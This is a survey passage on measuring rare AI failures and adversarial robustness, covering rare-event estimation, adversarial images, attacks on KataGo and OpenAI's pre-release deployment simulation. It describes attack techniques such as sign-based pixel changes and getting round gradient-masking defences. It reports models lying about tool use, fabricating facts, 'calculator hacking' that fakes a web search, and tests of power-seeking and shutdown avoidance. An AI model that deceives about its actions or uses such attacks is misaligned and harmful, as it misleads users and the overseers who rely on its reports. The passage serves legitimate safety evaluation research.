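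Yang and colleagues tested much rarer events whose probabilities they could establish independently. They adjusted the model's weights using a signal that rises as the event gets closer, so they needed no examples of the failure to start with. For one family of events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the adjustment itself. With 128 answers per estimate from GPT-2, 95% of estimates for events rarer than 1 in 10 million were within a factor of about 16 of the truth, averaged over events. That is imprecise, but 128 plain samples would almost always give an estimate of zero. The models were small, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, and the events were simple, such as the appearance of particular tokens. Yang and colleagues did not test whether an agent's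 real failures are as easy to find.

For a single prompt, testers can also calculate a lower limit on the rate of harmful answers that has no sampling error. Nazeri and colleagues search for harmful answers and add up the probabilities that the model gives them. If a search finds three different harmful answers with probabilities of 4, 2 and 1 in 100 million, the total rate is at least 7 in 100 million, however the search found them. If the opening words of an answer are already harmful, every continuation counts as harmful too, so the search does not have to complete each answer. Provided harmfulness is judged correctly, this method can prove that a model is not safe enough, but it can't prove that a model is safe, because the search may have missed some harmful answers.

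Other work applies importance sampling to the questions instead of the answers. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses school mathematics problems whose details can be varied to give a vast number of versions. A small set of versions causes a disproportionate share of the failures. The method finds these versions by repeatedly drawing questions and shifting the sampling towards those that the model gets wrong. For models with error rates between roughly 0.01% and 0.1%, it estimates the rate with a standard error of about 1% of the rate itself. Plain sampling would need about 39 million questions to match this for a model that fails on 0.0254% of them, the estimated rate for one setting of gpt-oss-20b. Failure rates differed by a factor of up to 2.4 among models that all scored above 99.9%.

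### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting divides a rare failure into a series of more common steps. Suppose a simulated car hits a pedestrian in one of every million drives. Engineers record the smallest gap between car and pedestrian in each drive, so a collision is a gap of zero.

1. They simulate 1,000 drives and keep the 100 with the smallest gaps. Suppose these all have gaps below 4 metres.
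2. They make many small random changes to the 100 drives, such as a slightly higher speed, and reject any change that takes the gap above 4 metres. A further acceptance rule keeps the drives in the proportions in which they occur in reality. The result is 1,000 drives with gaps below 4 metres.
3. They keep the 100 closest of these and repeat the process until a good share of the drives end in a collision.

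The failure rate is the product of the shares:

P(collision) = P(gap below 4 m) × P(gap below 2 m, given below 4 m) × …

Six steps with a probability of one in ten each give an estimate of 0.1⁶, or one in a million, from about 6,000 drives plus the rejected changes. If the drives at each step were independent, the standard error would be about 23% of the estimate, and plain sampling would need over 18 million drives to match it. In practice the stepwise method's error is larger, because drives that descend from the same parent resemble each other.

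The method requires a score that rises as the system approaches failure. If the camera freezes once in ten million drives, regardless of the distance to the nearest pedestrian, selecting near misses does not make a frozen camera more common. The engineers would then underestimate the collision rate for the same reason they would if an importance sampler missed the umbrellas.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) applied splitting to models that they could only query from outside, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They generated prompts from random numbers, so a small change to the numbers gave a related prompt. One of their scores was answer length, because answers that run to thousands of tokens waste computing resources. They could estimate the probability of extremely long answers with as few as 200 queries, whereas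 200 ordinary queries with no failures show only that the failure rate is below 1.5%.

The test prompts are strings of tokens that people may never type. Eshra and colleagues describe the probabilities as reference measures for comparing models, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in use. The estimates also varied substantially depending on which second model they used to turn numbers into prompts.

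### Scoring the estimates

The squared error in the Brier score is of little use for comparing these methods on rare events. If the true rate is one in a million, an estimate of zero has a squared error of only 10⁻¹², although a developer relying on it would conclude that the failure never happens. A score based on the logarithm of the estimate has the opposite problem, because a single estimate of zero makes it infinite.

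Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a proper scoring rule with an adjustable penalty. For a true rate q and an estimate p, the penalty is

∫ from q to p of (t − q) / (t + ε)^α dt

A small ε keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero, and α sets how much worse it is to underestimate than to overestimate. Multiplying each penalty by q^(α − 2) stops the more common events from dominating the average. If ε is negligible and α is 1.5, an estimate ten times too high and one ten times too low both receive a weighted penalty of about 2.96. If α is 2, the penalty is 1.40 for the high estimate and 6.70 for the low one.

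Parulekar and Liu compared methods for estimating how often a small language model's most likely next token is a particular token when the input is random text of a given kind. The true rates were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Methods that searched for inputs producing the token often found none and returned zero. An older method that recombines parts of the model's internal activity avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. Their own method applies splitting to the internal activity, and its estimates were less biased but varied more from one token to another.

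The best method depended on the penalty. With α = 1.5, splitting did best on two of the three models and roughly tied with the older method on the third. With α = 2, the older method did best because its errors were mostly overestimates, which are safer. A developer deciding whether to release a model might therefore prefer the older method, while one with too many alarms to investigate might prefer splitting.

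The "true" rates are estimates from about 4.3 billion random inputs. A token with a rate of one in a billion appears about four times among them, so its "true" rate has a standard error of nearly 50%. The models had one to four layers, and producing such estimates for a large commercial model would take too much compute.

### Clean records on multi-step tasks

Developers of AI agents, language models that carry out tasks with software tools, also break a rare event into steps. To find out whether an agent could complete a dangerous task, they divide it into milestones and start the agent several times from a prepared state before each one. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examines what developers can conclude if every attempt fails.

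One example uses published results for a task with four milestones. Two of Google's early Gemini models each failed all ten attempts at every milestone. If every milestone has the same success probability p, the probability that one model fails all forty attempts is (1 − p)⁴⁰, which is 2.5% when p is 8.8%. With 97.5% confidence, p is no higher than 8.8%, and the chance of passing all four milestones in a row is at most 0.088⁴, or about 1 in 16,600. Without milestones, the developers would need about 61,000 failed attempts at the whole task to support the same limit.

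A user or an agent can try more than once, and the risk then depends on what a failed attempt erases. If p is small and there are B attempts at k milestones, the chance of completing the task is roughly

B · pᵏ if every failure sends the agent back to the start, and

(B · p)ᵏ / k! if the agent keeps every milestone it has passed

With p = 0.1%, four milestones and 100 attempts, each a single try at one milestone, these probabilities are 1 in 10 billion and about 1 in 240,000.

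Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use the Gemini record of forty failures to calculate how many attempts an agent could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, it could make 169 attempts, or 185 by a more exact computer-assisted calculation. If it keeps its progress, it could make only 10. A developer who reports the record without describing how the agent can save its progress therefore leaves out much of the result.

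All these limits assume that, whatever has happened earlier, an agent in use never has a better chance of reaching a milestone than it had from the prepared state. The test does not check this assumption. Suppose that the agent finds a trick that works at every milestone in 1% of campaigns, and always fails in the rest. Multiplying the success rates from separate tests of the four milestones would give 0.01⁴, or 1 in 100 million, but the true chance of completing the task is 1%. Forty independent tests would still produce no successes about two-thirds of the time. Agents may also find a route that avoids the milestones. The paper cites earlier work by Højmark and colleagues, who found that milestone-based estimates can be lower than the agent's actual success rate on the whole task.

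### Extrapolating from near failures

The rule of three counts every trial without a failure equally, although some come closer to failure than others. One prompt may produce a harmful answer once in 1,000 tries and another once in a billion, and both will usually pass a single test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures this difference and uses it to predict failures when a model receives many more queries.

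They call the probability that a given query produces a certain behaviour its elicitation probability, p. Most queries in a test have a tiny p, and the danger comes mainly from the few with the largest. To predict how large p will be for the worst query in a bigger set, they convert it into a score:

ψ = −ln( −ln p )

The score rises with p. Extreme-value theory, which statisticians also use to predict floods larger than any on record, shows that the upper tails of many distributions approach one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the shape named after Emil Gumbel, for which the highest scores lie close to a straight line:

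ln( share of queries with a score above ψ ) ≈ a·ψ + b

They find a and b by fitting this line to the ten highest scores in the test, then extend the line to queries too rare to appear in the test.

On this line, every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p for the worst query by the same factor. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the worst 10 each have a p of at least 1 in 10,000, and the single worst has a p of 1 in 1,000. The values of −ln p are 9.2 and 6.9, so the factor is 0.75. Multiplying by 0.75 twice more gives 5.2 and 3.9, so the worst of 10,000 queries should have a p of about 0.6%, and the worst of 100,000 about 2%.

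A developer may also care about the chance that at least one of n answers is harmful:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The chance of at least one failure can be high even if no single query is likely to cause one. With 500,000 queries that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, it is over 99%.

To test the forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries on each of 19 topics, all asking for hazardous technical information. They mostly measured the probability that a query would produce one fixed harmful answer, because they could calculate it without sampling thousands of answers. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

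The results were less precise across all combinations of model and sample size, with tests of 100 to 1,000 queries: 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. A simpler method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the worst p in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the straight line, and an underestimate is the more dangerous mistake before a release.

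In a smaller experiment, the researchers drew at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and counted how many contained useful harmful information. Forecasts of the worst p had an average error of 0.17 and were right 75% of the time about whether it would exceed 50%.

To study ordinary use, the researchers also wrote 100,000 sets of background instructions, such as those a company might give a model that assists its sales staff. They then asked a model multiple-choice questions about actions such as gaining power or avoiding being switched off. Forecasts of the worst p were off by 0.05 on average. The average error rose to 0.14 when no instructions in the small test had raised p above 0.5, which is when a developer would most need a forecast.

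The forecast comes from a line fitted to only ten scores, so it can change considerably depending on which queries are in the test. The largest sets in the experiments were at most 1,000 times as big as the tests, while popular models receive billions of queries a day. Extending the line to that volume assumes that no new kind of query with a different tail becomes important as the number of queries grows.

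Angell and colleagues combined this approach with importance sampling to estimate the probability of any harmful answer, rather than of one fixed wording. They used 30% of a set of 7,725 queries to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. However, the set consisted of 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests and was split at random, so almost every query in the 70% was a rewording of one in the 30%.

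### Which estimates depend on the recorded inputs

Only some of these methods take their input distribution from records of use. For each method's estimate, the table shows what varies at random and what testers must add before applying the estimate to a released system.

| Evidence | What varies | Needed for a claim about use |
|---|---|---|
| Clean trials, such as test miles | Inputs from records or test use | Inputs in use have the same frequencies |
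| Importance sampling of driving scenes | Scenes chosen by the testers | Correct frequencies p(x) for the weights |
| Angell and colleagues, Yang and colleagues, Nazeri and colleagues | Answers to one fixed prompt | The frequency of each prompt in use |
| *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* | Details in a set of question templates | Questions in use resemble the templates |
| Parulekar and Liu | Text from a chosen source | Text in use comes from the same source |
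| Eshra and colleagues | Artificial prompts | A link between these prompts and real ones |
| Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues | Attempts from prepared states | No better chances from states reached in use |
| Jones and colleagues | Queries from a test set | Queries in use have the same distribution |

Importance sampling makes it easier to update the failure rate when conditions change in a known way. In the simulator, the detector failed on a tenth of the scenes with low sun and pale clothes. If those scenes make up 1% of driving in a seaside town instead of 0.1%, the engineers can change the weights and get a new rate of 1 in 1,000 without running another test. Reweighting clean trials is less useful, because 10,000 ordinary scenes contain only about ten with that combination.

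The estimates for a fixed prompt don't depend on recorded inputs, because they use the model's own probabilities. But a small change in the prompt can matter more than any error in the estimate. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to trick the target model. For one request, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. The rate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how often the model will answer harmfully when thousands of users ask the same thing in their own words.

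To turn such estimates into a rate for a product, developers need a sample of what users type. They can take it from past use or a small trial release, though old conversations have the same shortage of rare cases. Jones and colleagues tested only the effect of having more queries, and they assume that the test queries and the later ones come from the same distribution. They note that this assumption can fail when people use a model in new ways, or when an adversary adjusts queries after seeing the model's responses.

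## What do recorded data say about conditions an adversary chooses?

An adversary who finds one input that a pedestrian detector gets wrong can reuse it, so a failure too rare to appear in any test can happen as often as the adversary likes.

### Average error and worst-case error

An ordinary test estimates a model's average error over the distribution p of images x and labels y:

average error = E over (x, y) from p of [ 1 if f(x) ≠ y, otherwise 0 ]

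Here E stands for the average and f(x) is the model's answer. To include an adversary, engineers first have to state which changes δ the adversary may make, such as altering each pixel by at most ε. If Δ is the set of permitted changes, the worst-case error is

worst-case error = E over (x, y) from p of [ 1 if f(x + δ) ≠ y for at least one δ in Δ, otherwise 0 ]

An image now counts as an error if at least one permitted change to it would make the model wrong. The error rate is still an average over recorded images, because this adversary chooses the change but not the original image.

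The margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality still applies to that outer average. The term inside the brackets is harder to measure, because nobody can try every permitted change. If the model withstands the changes that testers do try, they have only a lower limit on its worst-case error. Developers of a defence have to show that no attack can succeed, because one successful attack is enough to refute the defence, as Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*.

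### Why random changes find nothing

Suppose a simple detector multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results to get a score, and reports a pedestrian if the score is above zero. One image of a pedestrian scores 0.5. An adversary may change each pixel by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about two and a half of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image.

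The adversary darkens every pixel with a positive weight and brightens every pixel with a negative one. Each change lowers the score by only 0.0001, but they all push in the same direction:

chosen change: 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1.0

The score falls to −0.5 and the detector misses the pedestrian. If testers instead brighten or darken each pixel at random, most of the effects cancel, and the typical movement is

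random change: √10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01

The effect of a random change would have to be 50 times its typical size to hide the pedestrian, and Hoeffding's inequality puts the probability of that below 1 in 10⁵⁰⁰. After a million random changes without a failure, testers could use the rule of three to conclude, correctly, that random changes cause failures less than three times in a million. The adversary would still succeed on the first try. The difference is greater for larger inputs, because the effect of a chosen change grows with the number of pixels, while the effect of a random change grows only with the square root of that number.

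The adversary needs to know only the sign of each weight. Anyone who can see the score can find the signs by changing one pixel at a time, which takes about 10,000 queries.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) proposed that many tiny changes add up in deep networks in the same way. This explanation is probably incomplete. It assumes that a network behaves almost linearly around any image, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks were less linear in the direction of an attack than in random directions.

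### A Go program that lost to weak opponents

Go is a board game in which players surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo, a Go program that learned by playing against itself, is far stronger than any person. It was the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program to beat it, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. This adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read the network's weights, and it had to follow the rules of Go.

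The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played straight from its network, without searching ahead. The researchers then prevented KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

They repeated the training against this defended version and got a different attack. The new adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. The attack also works on KataGo without the passing rule:

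| KataGo's search steps per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 steps. At 10 million steps, a move takes over an hour on a good home computer. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

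The adversary plays Go badly enough to lose to human amateurs, so KataGo's strength in ordinary games did not predict how it would do against this opponent. KataGo's confidence was also misleading. For most of a losing game, it typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99%, often until one move before it lost the ring.

As far as the researchers know, people had used KataGo since 2019 without finding this weakness. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, without help from a computer.

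### A collection of past attacks is also a record

In December 2022, KataGo's developer changed its training so that 0.08% of games started from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the latest network. By the rule of three, its true win rate was below about 6%, with 95% confidence.

That figure was accurate for an opponent that never changes. But Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new networks, and it won 47% of 400 games, even though KataGo searched 4,096 steps per move instead of 32. A file of past attacks is a recorded distribution like any other, so a test on it estimates how often those attacks will succeed. An adaptive adversary chooses inputs after studying the model and its defences, and has no reason to repeat past attacks.

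*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. In the first, KataGo's developer added more ring positions to the training games. In the second, a defender and an attacker took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The table gives the share of games each defended program lost. The last column gives the results when the program searched 65,536 steps per move.

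| Defence | Lost to earlier attacks | Lost to a newly trained attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training | 0% | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A few per cent | 42% |
| Transformer network | 2.5% | 78% |

All three new attacks in the table still used a ring, but they differed in its size, its place and the stones inside it. A person who understands one version can easily defend against the others. The programs had learned to handle the examples in their training games without learning what those examples had in common. This is another case of missing combinations, but here an opponent is looking for them.

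The defences did make attacks take more computation. One new adversary won 81% of games against the nine-round defender when the defender searched 512 steps per move, but only 4% when the defender searched 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any single fixed attack took little computation, so training on a large enough variety of attacks might eventually work. In their nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them.

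### How defended image classifiers failed

Attacks on image classifiers have a longer history. Most use the gradient, which measures how much each pixel affects the model's error. The simple detector's gradient comes from its weights, but a deep network's gradient changes from image to image, so the attacker follows it in many small steps.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted in 2018 by ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The defences' designers claimed that all nine resisted attackers with full access to the model. Seven worked by making the gradient useless, which stopped standard attacks without removing the inputs that fool the model.

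Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest 0.1 before classification. A very small change to a pixel then usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and gives an attack no direction to follow. The attacker can get around this by calculating the gradient as if there were no rounding, since the rounded image is nearly the same as the original. Other defences alter the image at random, and the attacker can get around these by averaging the gradient over many random draws.

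With such methods, Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy of six of the seven defences to between 0% and 9%, using only changes no larger than each defence's developers said it could withstand. The seventh was still 55% accurate. The two defences that did not hide the gradient both used adversarial training, in which developers attack the model throughout training and teach it to classify the altered images correctly. Their accuracy under attack was 47% and 15%.

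The researchers also listed five warning signs of a hidden gradient, based on how earlier defences had failed. One is that random search finds successful changes where a gradient attack finds none. They cautioned that the list might be incomplete, but other developers began to treat it as a sufficient test. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that a defence can show none of the signs and still owe its apparent robustness to a hidden gradient.

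By 2020, developers commonly tried adaptive attacks on their own defences before publishing. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still broke thirteen published defences whose developers had done this. No single method would have broken all thirteen, and they concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated and have to be designed for each defence.

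Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues partly disagree in *RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust image models. They argue that a standard set of attacks can measure robustness fairly accurately if the ranking excludes models that have no usable gradient, behave randomly, or run an optimisation procedure on each input. Even so, they invite outsiders to attack the ranked models adaptively and want to publish the lowest accuracy that anyone achieves.

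### Robust image classification today

On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, RobustBench lets the attacker change each colour value by up to 8 of 255 steps. Croce and colleagues list an ordinary network with 94.78% accuracy on unaltered images and 0.00% under attack. The top model scores 93.68% on unaltered images and 73.71% under attack, up from 59.53% under attack for the best entry from 2019, but it still misclassifies about a quarter of the images under attack.

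The top model dates from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists it first. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a review of 186 models from the ranking, puts a different 2024 model first with 75.28%, while RobustBench lists that model at 73.10%. No model in the ranking is newer than 2024. On ImageNet, where the attacker may change each value by only 4 steps, the most robust model in the review scores 78.80% on unaltered images and 62.12% under attack.

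Robust models also make more mistakes on unaltered images. Bunzel compared them with ordinary models of identical design and found that their accuracy was lower by an average of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. He took the ordinary models' scores from published sources instead of retesting them, so differences in training may account for part of the gap.

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), which introduced the top CIFAR-10 model, estimates that matching human performance with current methods would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. People score only about 90% on the attacked images, because roughly a tenth of these have changed so much that the original label no longer fits. The worst-case error rests on the assumption that no permitted change alters the correct answer. This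 is sometimes false for small, blurry pictures, so the error can be too high as well as too low.

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) finds no practical, scalable and provably robust defence for deployed systems that process both text and images.

### What a robustness certificate covers

A robustness certificate is a proof that no change to a given input within a stated radius can alter the model's answer. Unlike a collection of recorded attacks, it covers attacks within that radius that nobody has thought of yet.

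If each pixel changes by at most ε, the simple detector's score changes by at most ε times the sum of its weights' absolute values, which is 10,000 × 0.01 = 100. This proves that changes smaller than 0.5/100, or 0.005 per pixel, cannot alter the detector's classification of the image with a score of 0.5.

Deep networks are too complicated for such a simple sum. A common alternative, randomized smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of the image, has the network classify each copy, and takes the majority answer. A small change to the image can shift the votes only so far. If the noise has standard deviation σ and a share p of all possible noisy copies gets the majority answer, that answer can't change within a radius of

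σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. This radius limits the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, it is about 0.58. An ordinary colour image for a classifier has about 150,000 values, so an attacker who spreads a change of that size evenly can alter each value by about 0.0015, less than half a brightness step. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* reports that certified radii are typically smaller than changes people can't see, and that smoothing needs a lot of computation. Since testers can only estimate p from a sample of copies, the certificate also carries a small chance of error.

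A certificate covers only changes within its radius. A printed pattern on a jacket changes a few pixels by a large amount, and tilting the camera changes nearly all of them, so both usually fall outside it. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) cites a "Shadow Attack" that Ghiasi and colleagues designed to break certified defences. If the proof is correct, any such attack must change the image by more than the certified radius.

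A certificate also guarantees only that the answer stays the same. If the detector misses a pedestrian in the original image, the certificate guarantees that it will keep missing that pedestrian. Each certificate applies to only one image. When developers report that 60% of their test images have a correct answer and a certificate, that share is an average over recorded images, and like any other test score, it can fall on images taken at night.

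### Opponents who respond to deployment

Some opponents change their behaviour only after a model goes into use. Suppose a bank's records contain 100 frauds, of which 80 were transfers of over $1,000 to a new account. A filter that blocks such transfers catches 80% of the fraud in a test on these records. The next 100 frauds would have followed the same pattern, but the fraudsters notice the filter and reduce 70 of the 80 large transfers to $900. The filter now catches 10% of fraud, although the test result was correct for fraud committed before the filter was in use.

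If authors of malicious software can get a copy of the detector, they can run it on each new version of their program and release only the versions it doesn't flag. The detector then misses nearly everything they release, however well it scored on old samples.

Researchers call this performative prediction: the model's predictions change the outcomes that it is supposed to predict. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes it as a distribution shift in response to deployment and counts adversarial attacks as a special case. If D(θ) is the distribution that arises after someone deploys a model with parameters θ, the quantity of interest is the performative risk:

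performative risk = E over z from D(θ) of [ loss of model θ on case z ]

An ordinary test uses cases from before deployment, when D(θ) did not yet exist. Retraining on new data changes θ, which changes the distribution again. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes this cycle as common wherever predictions concern people.

KataGo went through this cycle in public. The developer added new training positions in response to the 2022 attack, and a retrained attack won 47% of games against the May 2023 network. By December 2023, KataGo had received more than twice as much of this defensive training, but another newly trained attack won 65% of games at the same search depth. The developer added examples of the latest attacks in February 2024. By May, Tseng and colleagues had another adversary that won more than half its games, even against a much deeper search. The adversaries also had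 more training each time, so these figures do not show that the defence made KataGo weaker.

People who are not adversaries also respond to predictions. *Performative Prediction* (2023) traces this idea to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who thought it made economic forecasts impossible, and notes that traffic forecasts can turn out wrong because drivers react to them. Suppose 80% of drivers take the coast road when there is no forecast, and forecasting a share p changes this to 0.8 − 0.6p. If the forecaster publishes the recorded 80%, only 32% of drivers take the road. But a forecast of 50% comes true, because 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. Later scholars argued against Morgenstern that such a self-consistent forecast exists whenever the outcome depends continuously on the forecast. Fraudsters' responses need not be continuous. If they always move to just below the bank's limit, no limit predicts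 where the fraud will be, and lowering it blocks more honest customers.

### Whether tiny changes are a realistic threat

Most research on adversarial images permits only changes too small to notice. Justin Gilmer and colleagues argue in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) that researchers who study a set of rules for attackers for security reasons should give at least one convincing real situation in which an attacker would have to follow those rules. Someone who wants a car's detector to miss them doesn't need to keep the change invisible and could wear dark clothes or step out from behind a van.

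Croce and colleagues reply that research on small changes has other uses, such as making models easier to interpret and more resistant to changes they were not trained on. They report that training networks to resist small changes helps on average across many kinds of distortion, but their own example shows that it can reduce accuracy on a particular kind. On CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog, an ordinary network was right 74.4% of the time, while three networks trained to resist small changes scored between 22.0% and 38.8%.

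An adversary who may make any change can also make small ones, so a model that fails when only small changes are allowed also fails under any broader rules that include them. Testing small changes is therefore a good way to refute a claim of robustness, but passing such a test is little evidence that a model can handle jackets, fog or vans.

The Go results answer part of the objection. Those adversaries made only legal moves and had no need to hide anything, so the weakness to chosen inputs is not a by-product of requiring changes to be invisible. But the example also supports Gilmer and colleagues' demand, because the rules of Go settle what an opponent can do. No such rules exist for a pedestrian detector, so engineers have to work out which changes an adversary could make from what people on a street can wear, carry or stick to a sign. A search for failures, whether by people or by AI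 auditors, covers only the changes the engineers have thought to include.

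## How well do pre-release tests of language models predict their behaviour in use?

The developer of a chatbot already in use can test the next version on records of what people typed to the current one, instead of inventing test inputs. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, uses such records to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) describes this method and compares its forecasts with what happened after release.

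### How deployment simulation works

Deployment simulation uses conversations such as one in which someone asks the current model for help with a spreadsheet, gets an answer, and then asks a follow-up question.

1. The researchers draw user messages at random from recent conversations, after software has removed names and other identifying details. They keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, here the follow-up question, and delete the rest.
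2. The new model writes the next reply. The current model's first answer stays in the conversation.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
4. Another language model, the grader, checks each reply for every tracked kind of misbehaviour, using fixed instructions. The share of replies that it marks is the forecast.
5. After release, the researchers run the same grader on the new model's real replies and compare the two rates.

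The grader is the same before and after release, so its consistent mistakes don't show up in the comparison. If it fails to detect a certain kind of lie, that lie is missing from both the forecast and the measured outcome. A good match therefore means that the researchers can forecast how often the grader will flag misbehaviour, which may differ from how often the model actually misbehaves.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as hate or encouragement of self-harm, and most of the other nine concern dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a web search.

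The data leave out much of OpenAI's traffic. The researchers excluded users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, temporary chats, OpenAI's own employees, business accounts, conversations with attachments, and all use through the interface that other companies build products on. They also excluded Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, from the main study and looked only at the "Thinking" versions of each model, which reason at length before answering. There is no direct evidence that the forecasts are accurate for any of these excluded uses.

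The researchers made their forecasts for the earlier releases in hindsight. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. After looking, they found and corrected two mistakes in the figures used for comparison. One correction made the rival method stronger, and the other removed an error that had made the simulation look better than it was. The results below include both corrections.

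### Direction and size of the change

A developer may first want to know whether a kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common. OpenAI already had a test for this, called Challenging Prompts, which uses real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. It covers nine of the harmful-content categories, so three changes of model give 27 comparisons.

In 13 of the 27 comparisons, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these and Challenging Prompts in 7. Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts were on extremist content, where no model failed on any prompt, so the test gave no direction. In the 14 comparisons with smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and Challenging Prompts 9 times. When the researchers included the categories that Challenging Prompts does not cover, the simulation correctly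 predicted the direction of 84% of the larger changes.

Forecasting the rate itself is harder. The natural baseline is to assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one. The table shows six of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Category | Previous model | Forecast | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
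| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation came closer than the no-change assumption in 11 of the 20 categories. But the researchers had registered average log loss over all categories as their measure, which gives common behaviours more weight. On this measure the simulation did slightly worse (p = 0.66 for the hypothesis that it would do better). Its excellent forecast for lying about tools and its poor one for fabricated facts almost cancelled out, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining shortfall.

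Williams and colleagues point out that many rates hardly changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which makes a prediction of "no change" hard to improve on. The simulation had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. This explains the result but is of limited help before a release, when nobody yet knows which rates will change.

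The researchers converted the Challenging Prompts results into rates using data from earlier models. The simulation did better than these rates in 6 of 9 categories and on average log loss (p = 0.047). The researchers don't count this result as confirmation of their hypothesis, because they had corrected the comparison after seeing the outcomes.

They also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and observed rates, on a logarithmic scale, across 60 pairs of category and release. Part of this correlation must come from how widely the rates vary between categories. Fabricated facts are far more common than extremist content in every model, so even last year's rates would correlate well with this year's.

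### Why the largest forecast was wrong

Calculator hacking is when a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. It first appeared in GPT-5.1. For GPT-5.4, the rate forecast from the simulation was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. A forecast that the rate would not change would have been wrong by a factor of 3.2.

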